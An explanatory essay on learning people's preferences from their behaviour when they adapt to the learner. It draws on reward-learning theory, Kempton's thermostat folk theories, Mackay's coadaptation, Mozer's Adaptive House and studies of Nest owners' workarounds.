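# Learning preferences from people who adapt to the learner

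## Behaviour, preference and the assumption that links them

A learning thermostat builds its own heating schedule from the adjustments people make to it. Suppose it has set the target temperature, or setpoint, to 19 °C for a winter evening, and a resident turns it up to 23 °C. This is an override, a manual change to a setting that the system chose. The thermostat logs the change and could then heat every evening to 23 °C, raise the schedule by a degree, or treat tonight as an exception. Which response would suit the resident depends on why they made the change, and the log does not record the reason.

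Designers of recommender systems, household robots and chatbots trained on people's ratings want to know what people want, but they have to infer it from a record of what people did. To do this, they need an assumption about how preferences lead to behaviour.

### Reward learning and the noisy-choice model

Reward learning means inferring a reward, a numerical measure of what a person wants, from their choices, corrections or demonstrations. Researchers took it up because rewards are hard to write by hand. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that most kinds of evidence fit one scheme. The learner treats whatever the person did as a choice from a set of options. It translates each option into the outcome it would bring about, then looks for rewards under which the chosen outcome scores higher than the others. Jeon et al. call the translation step grounding.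 When someone switches a robot off, the options are pressing the button and leaving it alone, and the outcomes are a robot that stops and a robot that carries on. The press is therefore evidence that carrying on was worse. For the thermostat, the options are the temperatures on the dial, and the obvious grounding turns "23 °C" into an evening spent in a room at 23 °C.

The learner also needs a human model, an assumption about how a person's wants produce the behaviour it observes. The standard one allows for mistakes but makes costly mistakes rarer:

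P(option) ∝ exp(β × value of the option)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Each option's probability is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the options, so the probabilities add up to one. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. Choice is completely random at β = 0 and always optimal as β goes to infinity, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains. With only two options, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes as a popular way to link people's comparisons to a reward.

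For example, a dial might have three settings, 19, 21 and 23 °C, worth 0, 1 and 2 to a resident. With β = 1, the exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so this resident picks 23 °C about 67% of the time, 21 °C about 24% and 19 °C about 9%. The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer preferences from choices. A second candidate could be a resident who likes mild rooms, for whom the same settings are worth 1, 2 and 0. That resident would pick 23 °C only 9% of the time. If the learner starts at even odds, seeing the dial turned to 23 °C once raises its confidence in the first candidate to 88%.

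If the designer had assumed β = 3, the same turn of the dial would have produced 99.8% confidence. A designer who overestimates how precisely people choose will therefore be too confident in what one evening's behaviour shows. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β is particularly harmful to reward inference, and that estimating β from the person's behaviour helps.

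A better β helps less with systematic errors because, unlike random slips, they don't average out over many observations. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) concludes that if the noisy-choice model cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, nobody can use it to infer the right reward from behaviour.

Most work in this line also assumes that the person follows a fixed policy, but a new resident may still be finding out which temperature is comfortable. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning. They first assumed only that the person's average shortfall against the best choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which option is best by copying the person's latest choice, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better it is than the rest.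 This matters for heating, because a controller that trades comfort against fuel needs an estimate of how much the resident would mind 20 °C. Recovering that quantity is guaranteed if the person's estimates converge on the truth and their choices follow the noisy-choice formula throughout, but these are much stronger assumptions.

### The exogeneity assumption

The noisy-choice formula has a place for the options, for their value and for β. It has none for the algorithm that is watching. Leaving that out amounts to the exogeneity assumption: a person's response depends on the option offered and not on the algorithm that offered it. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, set it in a simple model. An algorithm *p* puts forward a proposition *Z*, the person responds with some behaviour *B*, and *q* gives the probability of each response. Exogeneity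 then requires that

q(B | Z, p) = q(B | Z) for every algorithm p.

Exogeneity is a strong assumption. It implies that if a plain timer and a learning thermostat both propose 19 °C at six o'clock, the resident will turn the two up equally often and equally far. But overriding the timer affects only that evening, while overriding the learning thermostat may also affect the temperatures it proposes on later days, and a resident who knows this has a reason to act differently. Cen and colleagues give the example of a Facebook user who does not click on an interesting post because they expect the algorithm to show them too many like it afterwards.

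Exogeneity is different from rationality, though the two are easy to confuse, and behaviour can have either without the other. A resident who turns the dial at random satisfies exogeneity, provided the randomness is the same under every controller, while one who thinks carefully about what the thermostat will learn violates it. Adjusting β cannot repair the violation, because β describes how noisy a response is and exogeneity concerns what the response depends on. People can also break the assumption without acting strategically, since those who have got used to one machine will behave differently in front of another.

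### Kempton's two theories

The inference from behaviour to preference can fail even when people aren't thinking about the algorithm. The classic evidence comes from ordinary thermostats, which did not learn. *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) describes two folk theories Americans held about how their heating worked. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it steady. A Michigan farmer said that "once she gets up there she'll kick off automatically". In the valve theory, the thermostat works like a tap or a gas burner, and a higher setting makes heat flow faster. Bill, a well-educated informant in his thirties, compared the dial to a car's accelerator. If he came in cold, he might turn it up high, then down again after a while.

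In most homes the furnace runs at one rate, so the feedback theory is closer to how the heating works. Suppose someone with Bill's theory comes home to a cold house and sets the thermostat to 26 °C, wanting the room to reach perhaps 21 °C soon. A learner that grounds the setting as "an evening at 26 °C" will record a preference for a warmer room than the resident wants. The resident chose sensibly and the learner's arithmetic was correct, but the learner used the engineer's grounding instead of the resident's. If the resident turns the dial down once the room feels right, the timing gives a clue to the temperature they wanted. But residents sometimes forget, and then the log shows a whole evening at 26 °C.

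Bill also felt that turning the heat up high was wasteful, even sinful, so he sometimes set the thermostat to the temperature he expected to find comfortable and put up with the cold until the house warmed up. On those days his log would have matched the log of someone who held the feedback theory.

Kempton's interviews and behavioural data came from different households. He did exploratory interviews with 30 Michigan households, then eight longer interviews with 12 people about thermal comfort and thermostats. The behavioural data were hourly thermostat settings that Princeton researchers had recorded over two years in 26 New Jersey townhouses. In one house, the setting changed at about eight in the morning, at noon and in the early evening, when people's activities changed. In another, it changed nearly every hour that someone was awake, and ranged from 16 to 29 °C. Kempton attributed the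 second pattern to a valve theory, but he noted that a family quarrel over the temperature could produce the same record. His explanation is a reasonable hypothesis, but he could not test it because he had no interviews from any of the New Jersey houses.

His estimate that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory is also rough. Two of his 12 informants gave the theory in full and at least three more gave it in part. In a Welsh study of 38 homes, 62% of residents said a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat on full. Among 43 students in Massachusetts, the share who would overshoot ranged from 24% to 46%, depending on which questions came first. *Case studies of mental models in home heat control* (Revell and Stanton, 2014) identified the feedback theory among British householders but found their other accounts of the thermostat ambiguous, and argued for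 studying all of a home's heating controls together. *How People Actually Use Thermostats* (Meier, Aragon and colleagues) found that many people used a programmable thermostat as an on-off switch, so a setting of 23 °C may mean little more than "on" to them.

The valve theory is also more reasonable than it sounds. Kempton pointed out that a person who comes in from the cold does not feel warm when the air first reaches the usual temperature, because clothes, skin and walls warm up more slowly. Somewhat hotter air is more comfortable for a short while. A setting of 26 °C might therefore reflect either a mistaken belief about how furnaces work or a correct belief about how bodies warm up, and a learner should respond differently to each.

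Economists and philosophers have made this point more generally. Hausman (2011) argues in *Revealed-Preference Theory* that the preferences economists work with determine choices only in conjunction with beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice and drop mental states altogether. On that definition, the resident who sets 26 °C prefers 26 °C, and inferring the preference from the setting cannot be a mistake. Most economists did not adopt Samuelson's definition.

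Reward learning has also studied people who, like believers in the valve theory, misunderstand the system they control. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft with thrusters. The players crashed a lot, and they steered as though gravity were weaker than it was. The researchers fitted the physics under which the players' moves would have made sense, then translated each move into one that had the intended effect in the real game. The players then landed far more often. In a separate simulation, a standard method learned the wrong reward when it assumed the user understood the real dynamics, and did much better when it used the fitted beliefs. To fit those beliefs, however, the researchers needed tasks whose goal they already knew, and such tasks are rarely available for a home thermostat.

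People's beliefs about a machine can also affect the preferences they state. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to compare clips of a self-driving car, one faster and one more cautious. Some participants had first watched the car drive well, and others had watched it crash. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen the car drive well (46 people per group, p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. The study is decent evidence that such beliefs affect stated preferences, but it does not reliably measure how much.

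### Four explanations of one changed log

Suppose the resident at the dial left the evening setting of 19 °C alone all through November, but since the first week of December the log has recorded an override to 23 °C almost every night. At least four things could explain the change.

- The resident is accommodating the system. The thermostat drops back to 16 °C at nine, the resident has noticed, and now stores up heat in the room beforehand. The temperature the resident wants is the same as in November.
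- The resident is steering the learner. The aim is a schedule of 21 °C, and 23 °C is an exaggeration meant to get there sooner. A person who chooses an action partly for its effect on what the system will learn is a strategic user.
- The preference has changed. After some weeks of warmer evenings, 19 °C no longer feels comfortable and the resident would now choose 23 °C under any controller.
- Circumstances have changed. An elderly guest is staying, or the resident has the flu, and things will go back to normal in January.

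A controller should fix its nine o'clock drop in the first case, settle on 21 °C in the second, adopt 23 °C in the third, and provide 23 °C for now in the fourth, without rewriting the schedule.

A change of preference is hard to separate from a change of circumstances. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* observes that nobody prefers coffee to beer in general, because the choice depends on whether it comes with breakfast or on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. If preferences rank fully described situations, then someone who turns the heating up when ill always preferred "23 °C with the flu" to "19 °C with the flu", and the illness did not change the ranking. But taken far enough, this reasoning would turn every change of preference into a change of circumstances, since some detail always differs between November and December. Deciding where to stop requires judging which details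 give a person a reason to choose differently. A thermostat's designer makes part of that judgement when deciding what the software records.

More data of the same kind may not settle which explanation is right. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) modelled a person as a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns wants into actions, and assumed that an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They proved that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour. The nightly 23 °C fits a resident who wants warmth and acts sensibly, but it also fits one who wants to be cold and always does the opposite of what would achieve it. Favouring the simplest account does not help, because the backwards account is about as simple as the sensible one. We can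 dismiss the backwards account only because of what we already assume about people, which no log contains. Those assumptions help less in choosing among the four explanations above, because all of them describe ordinary conduct.

Asking the resident is an obvious remedy, but it also has limits. In a survey of 20 low-income households in Wisconsin, Meier and colleagues found that 85% of respondents said they used their thermostat's programming features, but photographs showed 30% of the thermostats running a program.

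### When an inferred preference is valid

An inferred preference is valid if it still matches what the person wants under the system and conditions in which it will be used. Accurate prediction does not establish this, since in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof an observer who predicts every action perfectly still cannot tell what the person wants. A valid inference may also stop being valid when the algorithm changes. Cen and colleagues show that when users are strategic, data gathered under one algorithm cannot support reliable predictions about another.

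A learner can predict a person's behaviour correctly and still be wrong about their preference, even when the person isn't acting strategically. Suppose a resident wants the house at 21 °C but is a valve theorist, who believes that a higher thermostat setting heats it faster. The resident sets 26 °C every evening on coming home and turns it down half an hour later. A learner that predicts "26 °C at six o'clock" will be right every night. But if the manufacturer then adds a feature that warms the house in advance, the resident will come home to a room at 26 °C.

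## Coadaptation in a house that learned from its resident

After a few stuffy evenings of coming home to 26 °C, a resident who had been turning up the dial will leave it alone or turn it down. The thermostat will learn from that too, and the resident will then have to get used to its new schedule. This mutual adjustment between person and system is called coadaptation.

### Mackay and the mail filter

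The term "coadaptation" comes from Wendy Mackay, who studies how people use computers. In *Users and Customizable Software*, Mackay (1990) described the use of information technology as co-adaptive, meaning that people adapt to a technology and also adapt it to their own needs, and each process influences the other over time. The idea came from biology, where James Lovelock's book *Gaia* (1979) argued that living things both evolve to suit the atmosphere and change it, which alters the conditions for their later evolution. Biologists call this co-evolution. Mackay explains in *From Gaia to HCI* that a separate term was needed for people and software because they change each other much faster than species do and by different mechanisms.

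Mackay's main case was the Information Lens, an experimental program that filtered email using rules its users wrote. Its designers presented it as an automatic secretary that would sort messages before anyone read them. Some people disliked the idea of a machine handling mail they had not seen. One of them discovered that a debugging feature could run the rules on messages already in the inbox, and used it to file mail after reading it. Others heard about this and joined the trial, and the developers redesigned the program so that each user could keep several sets of rules. Users then changed their habits again, and some wrote "vacation rules" that deleted messages much more aggressively after a week or more away, as Mackay describes in *Responding to cognitive overload*.

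Mackay followed ten users through the redesign. At first, five sorted their mail before reading it and five sorted it afterwards. Once the software allowed both, seven did both. Most of the division came from a limit in the program, but an observer with only the earlier logs could easily have concluded that the two groups had different preferences.

The users and programmers of the Information Lens did all the adapting, since the system did not learn by itself. Mackay's research group, ex-situ, later extended coadaptation to systems that learn. Its *Human-computer partnerships* lists four relations: people learn to work within a computer's limits, people use computers in unexpected ways, computers adjust to people's past behaviour, and computers shape what people do.

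In one-sided personalization, only the computer adapts. A thermostat does this when it learns to warm the bedroom at 6:30 on weekdays because the resident has always got up then. If the resident starts getting up at 6:30 on Saturdays too, because the thermostat now warms the room at that time every day, the two are coadapting. The Saturday log will look just like the weekday log, but only the weekday habit existed before the thermostat arrived. More data should bring the learner closer to a fixed target in personalization, but in coadaptation the target moves, partly because of what the learner has already done.

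Mackay's definition of co-adaptation doesn't require either side to end up better off, although writers on AI often use the word approvingly. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), for example, treats co-adaptation as a step from explainable AI to effective teams of people and machines. In the most interesting early case in home automation, the central question is whether the resident ended up better off.

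### How the Adaptive House worked

In the 1990s Michael Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, ran an experiment in the house where he lived, a former three-room schoolhouse near Boulder built in 1905. *The Neural Network House* describes his aim of making a home that would program itself by observing its inhabitants, since few people want to program even a video recorder. The project was also called the Adaptive House, and its control software was called ACHE, for "adaptive control of home environments".

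ACHE received data from more than 75 sensors. They monitored the state of the lights and fans in each room, the thermostat setting, and whether doors and windows were open, and measured temperature, brightness, sound level and motion. The software could operate 22 banks of lights, six ceiling fans, a water heater, a furnace and two electric space heaters. An occupancy model tracked which parts of the house were in use. It kept counting a room as occupied when nobody moved, until someone appeared in a neighbouring room that had been empty. This rule prevented the lights from going out on someone who was sitting still.

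The system had two goals, to anticipate what the residents needed and to save energy. Either is easy alone: a controller could keep the house at 21 °C all the time, or switch everything off. Mozer combined them by pricing both in money and looking for the policy with the lowest long-run average cost:

J = E[ lim (1/κ) Σ ( d(xₜ) + e(uₜ) ) ], as κ goes to infinity

Here e(uₜ) is the cost of the energy used by the control decision u at time t, and d(xₜ) is the cost of the resident's discomfort when the house is in state x. The formula averages their sum over κ time steps and takes the expected value (E) because nobody knows in advance what the residents will do. Unlike energy, discomfort has no market price, so for the lights the software inferred it from overrides. *Lessons From An Adaptive House*, by Mozer, Dodier and colleagues, lists charges of 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity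 and 1 cent for each light whose level the resident adjusted by hand.

Lighting also posed a problem of timing. The controller had to respond to changes within about 200 milliseconds so that residents weren't left waiting in the dark. But if it made a new decision every 200 milliseconds, a resident who reached for the switch after ten seconds would be reacting to a choice made fifty decisions earlier, and the software would have trouble identifying which one. Mozer's group solved this by dividing time into event windows, each of which began with a notable event, such as someone entering a room or the daylight changing, and lasted until the next one. The controller made one decision at the start of each window and attributed all the costs within that window to it. Because the lights were slow to respond, a neural network predicted, four times a second, which parts of the house someone would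 enter in the next two seconds.

The lighting controller learned through Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the cost of each action in each situation. After each window it updated the estimate for the setting it had used:

new estimate = 0.7 × old estimate + 0.3 × cost just observed

The 0.3 is the learning rate, and it makes the estimate follow recent experience closely. Q-learning normally adds a term for an action's later costs, multiplied by a discount factor. Here the discount factor was zero, so the term disappeared. Mozer and colleagues justified this by noting that each lighting decision completely undoes the effect of the one before.

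The controller usually used the setting with the lowest estimated cost. In 5% of decisions, it tried the next dimmer setting instead, which Mozer called "testing" the inhabitant. If the inhabitant didn't complain, the dimmer setting's estimated cost fell, and eventually that setting became the preferred one.

### Six silent trials

The electricity price, the cost of a complaint, the learning rate and the 5% in this example come from the house, and the other numbers are illustrative. A 100-watt lamp has levels from 0 to 15, uses power in proportion to its level, and stays on for an hour after each decision. That hour costs 0.72 cents at level 15, 0.58 cents at level 12 and 0.43 cents at level 9.

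The resident once found level 9 too dim and turned it up. Assume that the estimate for level 9 now includes the whole cost of that complaint, so it stands at 1.43 cents. Level 12 has never drawn a complaint and is the preferred setting, and level 9 is the next cheaper one under consideration. Each time the controller tries level 9 and the resident does nothing, the estimate falls:

| Silent trials of level 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
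|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost (cents) | 1.43 | 1.13 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

After the sixth silent trial, the learner estimates that level 9 costs less than level 12 and switches to it. Only one decision in twenty is a trial, so this takes about 120 decisions on average. At four such decisions an evening, the lamp will be dimmer after about a month, and the household will save about a seventh of a cent for every hour the lamp is on.

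The resident can reverse this with one complaint, which raises the estimate for level 9 to 0.81 cents. But this time three silent trials, or about 60 decisions, are enough to bring it back below the estimate for level 12. To keep the brighter light, the resident has to go on complaining. If they correct level 9 in a fraction *f* of the windows in which it appears, its average cost is 0.43 + *f* cents, which is less than the cost of level 12 whenever *f* is below about one in seven. Someone who always dislikes level 9, but gets up to change it only one time in eight, will on average seem to prefer it to level 12.

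A resident who is happy with level 9 and one who is tired of correcting it produce the same log, so the controller makes the same update for both. People had reasons to put up with settings they disliked even before machines learned from them. When Mackay asked 51 staff members of a computing project at MIT what stopped them from customizing their software, 63% mentioned lack of time and only 12% said they weren't interested.

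The discount factor of zero makes this harder to detect. It is reasonable for lamps, because tonight's brightness doesn't affect how the bulb works tomorrow, but it can affect what the resident does. After ten corrections that did not last, a person may stop making them, and the formula has no term for this effect. If the resident sits in dim light on the eleventh evening and does nothing, the controller would count that as a success.

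### What the trials measured

Mozer and a colleague, Debra Miller, tested the lighting controller in the house. Their first run lasted 24 days. The energy cost fell fairly steadily, but the discomfort cost varied a lot, partly because a programming error had assigned some costs to the wrong decisions. They fixed the error partway through without restarting the training, and both costs then appeared to settle at a low level.

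The error need not have spoiled the later results. With a learning rate of 0.3, the old estimate for a setting has a weight of less than 3% after ten more trials of that setting. But a setting wrongly given a high cost would rarely get those ten trials, because the controller retried it only in occasional tests. The later, cleaner part of the run is therefore good evidence that the algorithm could settle down in a real house, but weaker evidence that it had found the best settings.

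A longer run covered about three months and more than 8,000 events, recorded only between seven in the evening and seven in the morning. Mozer and colleagues concluded that even as a prototype the system was "on balance a win". Daily life in the house tested the engineering severely and exposed problems that a demonstration would have missed, which the group then had to solve. But in both runs the discomfort cost mostly reflected manual corrections, plus small penalties for mistakes in predicting where people would go. A low figure shows that the resident seldom touched the switches, either because the lighting was good or because the resident tolerated it.

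In *The Neurothermostat*, Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier evaluated the group's heating controller in simulation instead. They assumed the resident's ideal temperature was known and fixed at 22.5 °C. Temperatures within a degree of that had no discomfort cost, and beyond it the cost grew with the square of the gap. They converted discomfort into dollars by estimating how much work a person would lose in a cold house and valuing that time at $28 an hour. Every ten minutes, the controller compared possible sequences of switching the furnace on and off over the next two hours, picked the cheapest, and carried out its first step.

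To plan ahead like this, the controller needed a forecast of when someone would be at home. The researchers tested the controller on eight months of records from the house, when it had a single resident. They calculated a daily cost that combined fuel and discomfort, so the differences are not savings on a heating bill. With a low weight on comfort, the learning controller cost $6.77 a day, compared with $7.85 for a constant temperature, $7.49 for a system that turned the heating up when someone arrived, and $8.12 for a thermostat with a fixed daily timetable. It also had the lowest cost when they tripled the weight on comfort.

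Mozer and colleagues tested all four controllers on the same record of the resident's comings and goings. The comparison is fair only if the resident would have kept the same hours under each controller. They stated this assumption, writing that whether the house is occupied "can reasonably be assumed to be independent of the indoor temperature". It also meant that the software did not need a new occupancy forecast for each heating plan it evaluated.

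### A resident who kept regular hours for the house

The project rested on a similar premise, that the system basically doesn't affect the residents' activities. This is close to the exogeneity assumption, and Mozer's own experience contradicted it. After living with ACHE, Mozer reported keeping a somewhat more regular schedule to suit the house. Mozer and colleagues list "mutual adaptation" among the project's lessons.

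The heating controller's method of forecasting occupancy shows how such a change could reinforce itself. Its inputs included how much of the time someone had been home around the same hour on the previous three days and on the same weekday over the past four weeks. Suppose the controller predicts that the resident will return at six and warms the house in time. The resident would rather stay out until eight, but goes home at six because the house will be warm. The software records a correct prediction, and that evening becomes evidence for predicting six again. After a month, the forecast could be nearly perfect without showing when the resident would choose to come home if the forecast didn't affect the choice.

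Mozer saw this as a virtue. The argument was that the house and the resident were converging on an ideal arrangement, and it can be broken down into steps:

1. The house discovers regularities in the resident's behaviour.
2. The resident becomes more regular in order to accommodate the house.
3. A more regular resident is easier to predict, so the house can provide more comfort for less energy.
4. An arrangement that provides more comfort for less energy is the ideal one.

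The first step has good support. Mozer and colleagues created artificial schedules with different amounts of irregularity and compared their forecasts with the simple guess that nothing would change. The forecast's squared error was 2% of the simple guess's error on a completely regular schedule and 74% on the most irregular one, which is still a useful improvement. The same simulations support the third step, since the controller's total cost tended to rise as the schedule became less regular. The second step rests on Mozer's account of one person's life, which is believable but tells us little about how often other people would do the same, or how far they would go.

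The fourth step is the weakest part of the argument, because the cost function includes fuel and discomfort at home but not what the resident gives up to be predictable. Judging by the simulation's own prices, this omission could matter. An hour of running the furnace cost 71 cents, so heating an empty house for an hour wasted at most that much. At $28 an hour, 71 cents is worth about a minute and a half of the resident's time. If coming home on schedule means giving up even five minutes that the resident values at that rate, the household loses more than it saves. The comparison is rough because the $28 was meant to measure lost work, not lost evenings, but the gap is large enough that a much lower rate would give the same result.

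Mozer's conclusion could still be right for some people. Someone might like having a reason to leave the office, and might be glad a year later that the house gave them one. In that case the regular schedule is a benefit in itself, and the arrangement is good because the resident approves of it. The lower cost that the controller calculates would not show that the arrangement is good, since the cost would fall in the same way for a resident who resented coming home early.

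The second step of the argument fails for a nurse who works day shifts one week and night shifts the next. The hospital sets the rota, so the nurse cannot become regular to suit the house without changing jobs. The house may still be useful, because Mozer pointed out that even irregular lives contain patterns people overlook. For example, someone who is out at three in the morning will probably still be out at four. In the simulations, the learning controller also beat all three fixed policies at every level of irregularity.

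But the simulated resident went to work each day, with varying hours, lunches at home and occasional trips, and was never a shift worker like the nurse. For the nurse, an average over the same weekday in the past four weeks would mix two weeks of days with two weeks of nights, and would predict a person who is half at home. The previous three days would be a better guide until the rota changed, and then they would be misleading too. The nurse would get a moderately helpful heating system, and there would be no ideal state for the two to converge on. Adapting where the job left room would not necessarily help either. If the nurse gave up breakfast with colleagues after a night shift because the house had already warmed up, the controller would record a lower cost even though the nurse had lost the breakfast.

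A second resident creates a different problem, because the heating forecast tracked only whether the home was occupied or empty. Suppose one partner reliably comes home at six and the other at any time between three and nine. Whenever the irregular partner arrives first, the other's punctuality has no effect on when the heating should start. Both would have to change to get the savings promised in the third step, and the one with the less flexible life would probably find it harder.

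They also share the lights. None of the sensors Mozer lists could identify who was in a room, so one person's corrections would change the setting for both. Suppose one partner is content with the imaginary lamp at level 9, while the other needs level 12 to read. The reader is the one in the room only one evening in eight, but corrects the lamp every time it is too dim. That is the same rate of complaint as in the earlier example, so level 9 has the lower average cost. The reader can keep correcting the lamp or read somewhere else. If the reader goes elsewhere, the complaints stop and the estimated cost falls further. The house and its residents may well have converged by then, but on an arrangement that suits only one of the two partners.

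### The resident was the designer

Mozer designed the Adaptive House and also supplied the evidence of mutual adaptation in it, and an ordinary resident would differ from Mozer in several ways. Mozer knew that the software counted a correction as a penalty and the absence of corrections as a sign that the resident was satisfied, and could act on that knowledge. Someone without it might leave a dim lamp alone for a few weeks without realizing that this taught the house to keep the lamp dim. Mozer also knew that the heating depended on forecasts of when the resident would come home, and so had a reason to keep regular hours. Most people would not think to keep regular hours for that reason. A researcher who has spent years on a system also has a stake in its success and may go to some trouble to make it work.

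These differences do not all have the same effect. A designer may adapt more than other people would, out of interest in the project, or may adapt more accurately, because they understand how the system works. Mozer's experience is one clear case, which is enough to establish that a learning house can change the behaviour it learns from, but we can't infer from it what a typical household would do.

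The system could share some of the designer's knowledge with residents. Mozer and colleagues recommend giving inhabitants information that helps them decide, such as the consequences of turning up the thermostat. A resident who learned that an extra two degrees would cost a dollar a night might well leave the thermostat alone. Their choice would be better informed, but it would also depend on what the system had told them. The log would need to record that message alongside the setting for anyone to interpret the setting correctly.

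## How households worked around learning thermostats

The Nest Learning Thermostat went on sale in October 2011 for $249, when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, call it the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. Unlike Mozer, people who bought a Nest had not designed its controller, so they had to guess which of their actions it learned from. Some of them changed how they used it based on their guesses.

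### How the Nest learned

A feature called Auto-Schedule built a heating and cooling schedule from the temperature changes people made. It produced a first version in about a week and kept revising it. Residents could edit the schedule by hand or switch the learning off. A second feature, Auto-Away, used a motion sensor in the wall unit. When the sensor had detected nobody for about two hours, the thermostat moved to an energy-saving temperature the resident had chosen.

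The schedule started out empty because of what happened in early trials, according to Nest Labs' *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014). People given a ready-made schedule tended to over-adjust it until it wasted more energy than if they had started with none. Nest Labs also tried turning the temperature down to levels people had never chosen, which annoyed them. The company's explanation was that people don't like being told what to do, but it published no figures for these trials. If this explanation is right, people were responding to where a temperature had come from as well as to the temperature itself, which the exogeneity assumption rules out.

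In 2014 Nest Labs redesigned Auto-Schedule to treat every adjustment as information about the temperature a person preferred at that time on that day of the week. The new version also used the room temperature, whether anyone was home, and the absence of adjustments, which it treated as a sign of satisfaction.

To estimate how much energy the new algorithm would save, the company needed records of what people wanted. It recognized that many of its records would be misleading, because owners had been reacting to the schedule the thermostat had learned. It therefore used the first four weeks of dial turns from thermostats whose owners had disabled Auto-Schedule soon after installation. The schedules the new algorithm produced from those turns saved 19.5% on heating and 23.1% on cooling, compared with holding each home at its user's 90th-percentile temperature. The old algorithm saved 13.9%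 and 17.0%.

Records from households that had turned the learning off are cleaner, but those households may have unusual habits. The estimate is also meant for households that leave the learning on, which will see the learned schedule and react to it. It applies to them only if they turn the dial much as the others did.

Google's fourth-generation Nest replaces Auto-Schedule with Smart Schedule. Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* explains that the feature still learns from people's adjustments, but owners can choose whether it changes the schedule automatically or only suggests changes for them to approve. The thermostats still use a sensor to tell whether anyone is home, and according to Google's *How smart home devices help presence sensing*, they also note when someone adjusts the temperature on the device. An adjustment can therefore be evidence of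 what temperature someone wants and also that they are home.

### Nineteen households with a Nest

Between February and September 2012, Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 households across eight American states. They recruited participants through email, social media and public posts about the Nest. In ten of the households, one person also kept a diary for three weeks, recording when people came and went, what they changed on the thermostat and what they thought of it. Of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostat, 18 were men and nine designed or developed software. Most participants were fairly affluent.

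Most participants were happy with the Nest overall, largely because of its display and phone app, but they disagreed about how well it learned. Nine said it remembered their settings well enough, and many of these nine kept regular hours or steady temperatures. Eight said the learning did not work well.

Better controls also made it easier for people to act on preferences that their old thermostat settings had not reflected. One woman had found her previous thermostat so confusing that when the house was too cold, even in summer, she put on a sweatshirt instead of changing the setting. Once she had a Nest, she adjusted the temperature when she was uncomfortable.

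Another participant said in February that the Nest seemed to understand what he liked, but by August he was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather, had come to stay, and the family had turned the temperature down for her. The Nest treated this temporary change as a lasting preference and made the cooler setting part of the daily routine. It could learn patterns tied to the time of day, but, as he put it, "we don't live by the clock". It also had no convenient way to mark a setting as temporary, which Yang and Newman proposed adding.

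### Kinds of workaround

People work around a system when they change how they use it to get a result that its normal use does not give. Nest owners found several workarounds, and each affected the evidence of their preferences differently.

Some people limited the adjustments they let the thermostat learn from. One man enjoyed adjusting his Nest throughout the first week, but then he looked at the schedule and found it "all over the map". He concluded that the thermostat memorized whatever he did, so he erased the schedule and started again, making no more than three changes a day. From then on, he made only the adjustments he was willing to have repeated, rather than one every time he felt too warm or too cold.

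Others let the Nest learn a schedule and then corrected it. One participant removed the small changes from his schedule so that the thermostat would not "be making all those little changes all the time".

A professor with a partner and two children entered the schedule by hand to prevent the Nest from learning from the rest of the family. He believed that they set the temperature needlessly high or low and often forgot to change it before going out. He may have been right, but Yang and Newman interviewed only him. We don't know whether the others were comfortable with the schedule he chose, so it can't be taken as the whole household's preference.

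People also gave the thermostat false or staged evidence about whether they were home. A software developer working at home noticed the house getting warm. Auto-Away had come on, and the temperature had reached about 27 °C. He set it back to 23 °C and turned Auto-Away off. Unsure whether that would solve the problem, he walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours to make sure it detected him. A week later he discovered that the air conditioning had been running all day in an empty house. He regretted turning Auto-Away off but left it off because he expected it to come on again while he was home.

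Other owners did the reverse and set their thermostats to Away while they were at home. They did this to save energy, according to Google's *Say hello to Eco Temperatures*, but the setting also signaled to their other devices that the house was empty, so cameras could switch on and lights could go off. Choosing Away could therefore mean either that the owner had gone out or that the owner wanted to save energy. Google responded by separating the energy-saving temperature from the signal that nobody was home.

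One woman stopped relying on Auto-Away after finding that it had failed to detect her family's absences for several days during the hottest week of the summer. Instead, she wrote a schedule that kept the air conditioning from running during the day. In four of the ten diary households, Auto-Away wasted energy at least once by failing to turn on when people were out.

One of the 19 households had abandoned its Nest. Abandonment can distort the data more than any of the workarounds, though it isn't strictly one itself. If the people a learning thermostat serves worst remove it, a manufacturer studying the thermostats still in use will see data mostly from the people it suits.

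### A year later

Yang, Newman and Forlizzi followed up nine of the households in August and September 2013 for *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (2014). They interviewed 15 people, who had by then lived with a Nest for 12 to 21 months. Many could not remember when they had last checked the schedule or the record of energy use. Only two said they still paid attention to the thermostat to save energy, and most touched it only to change the temperature.

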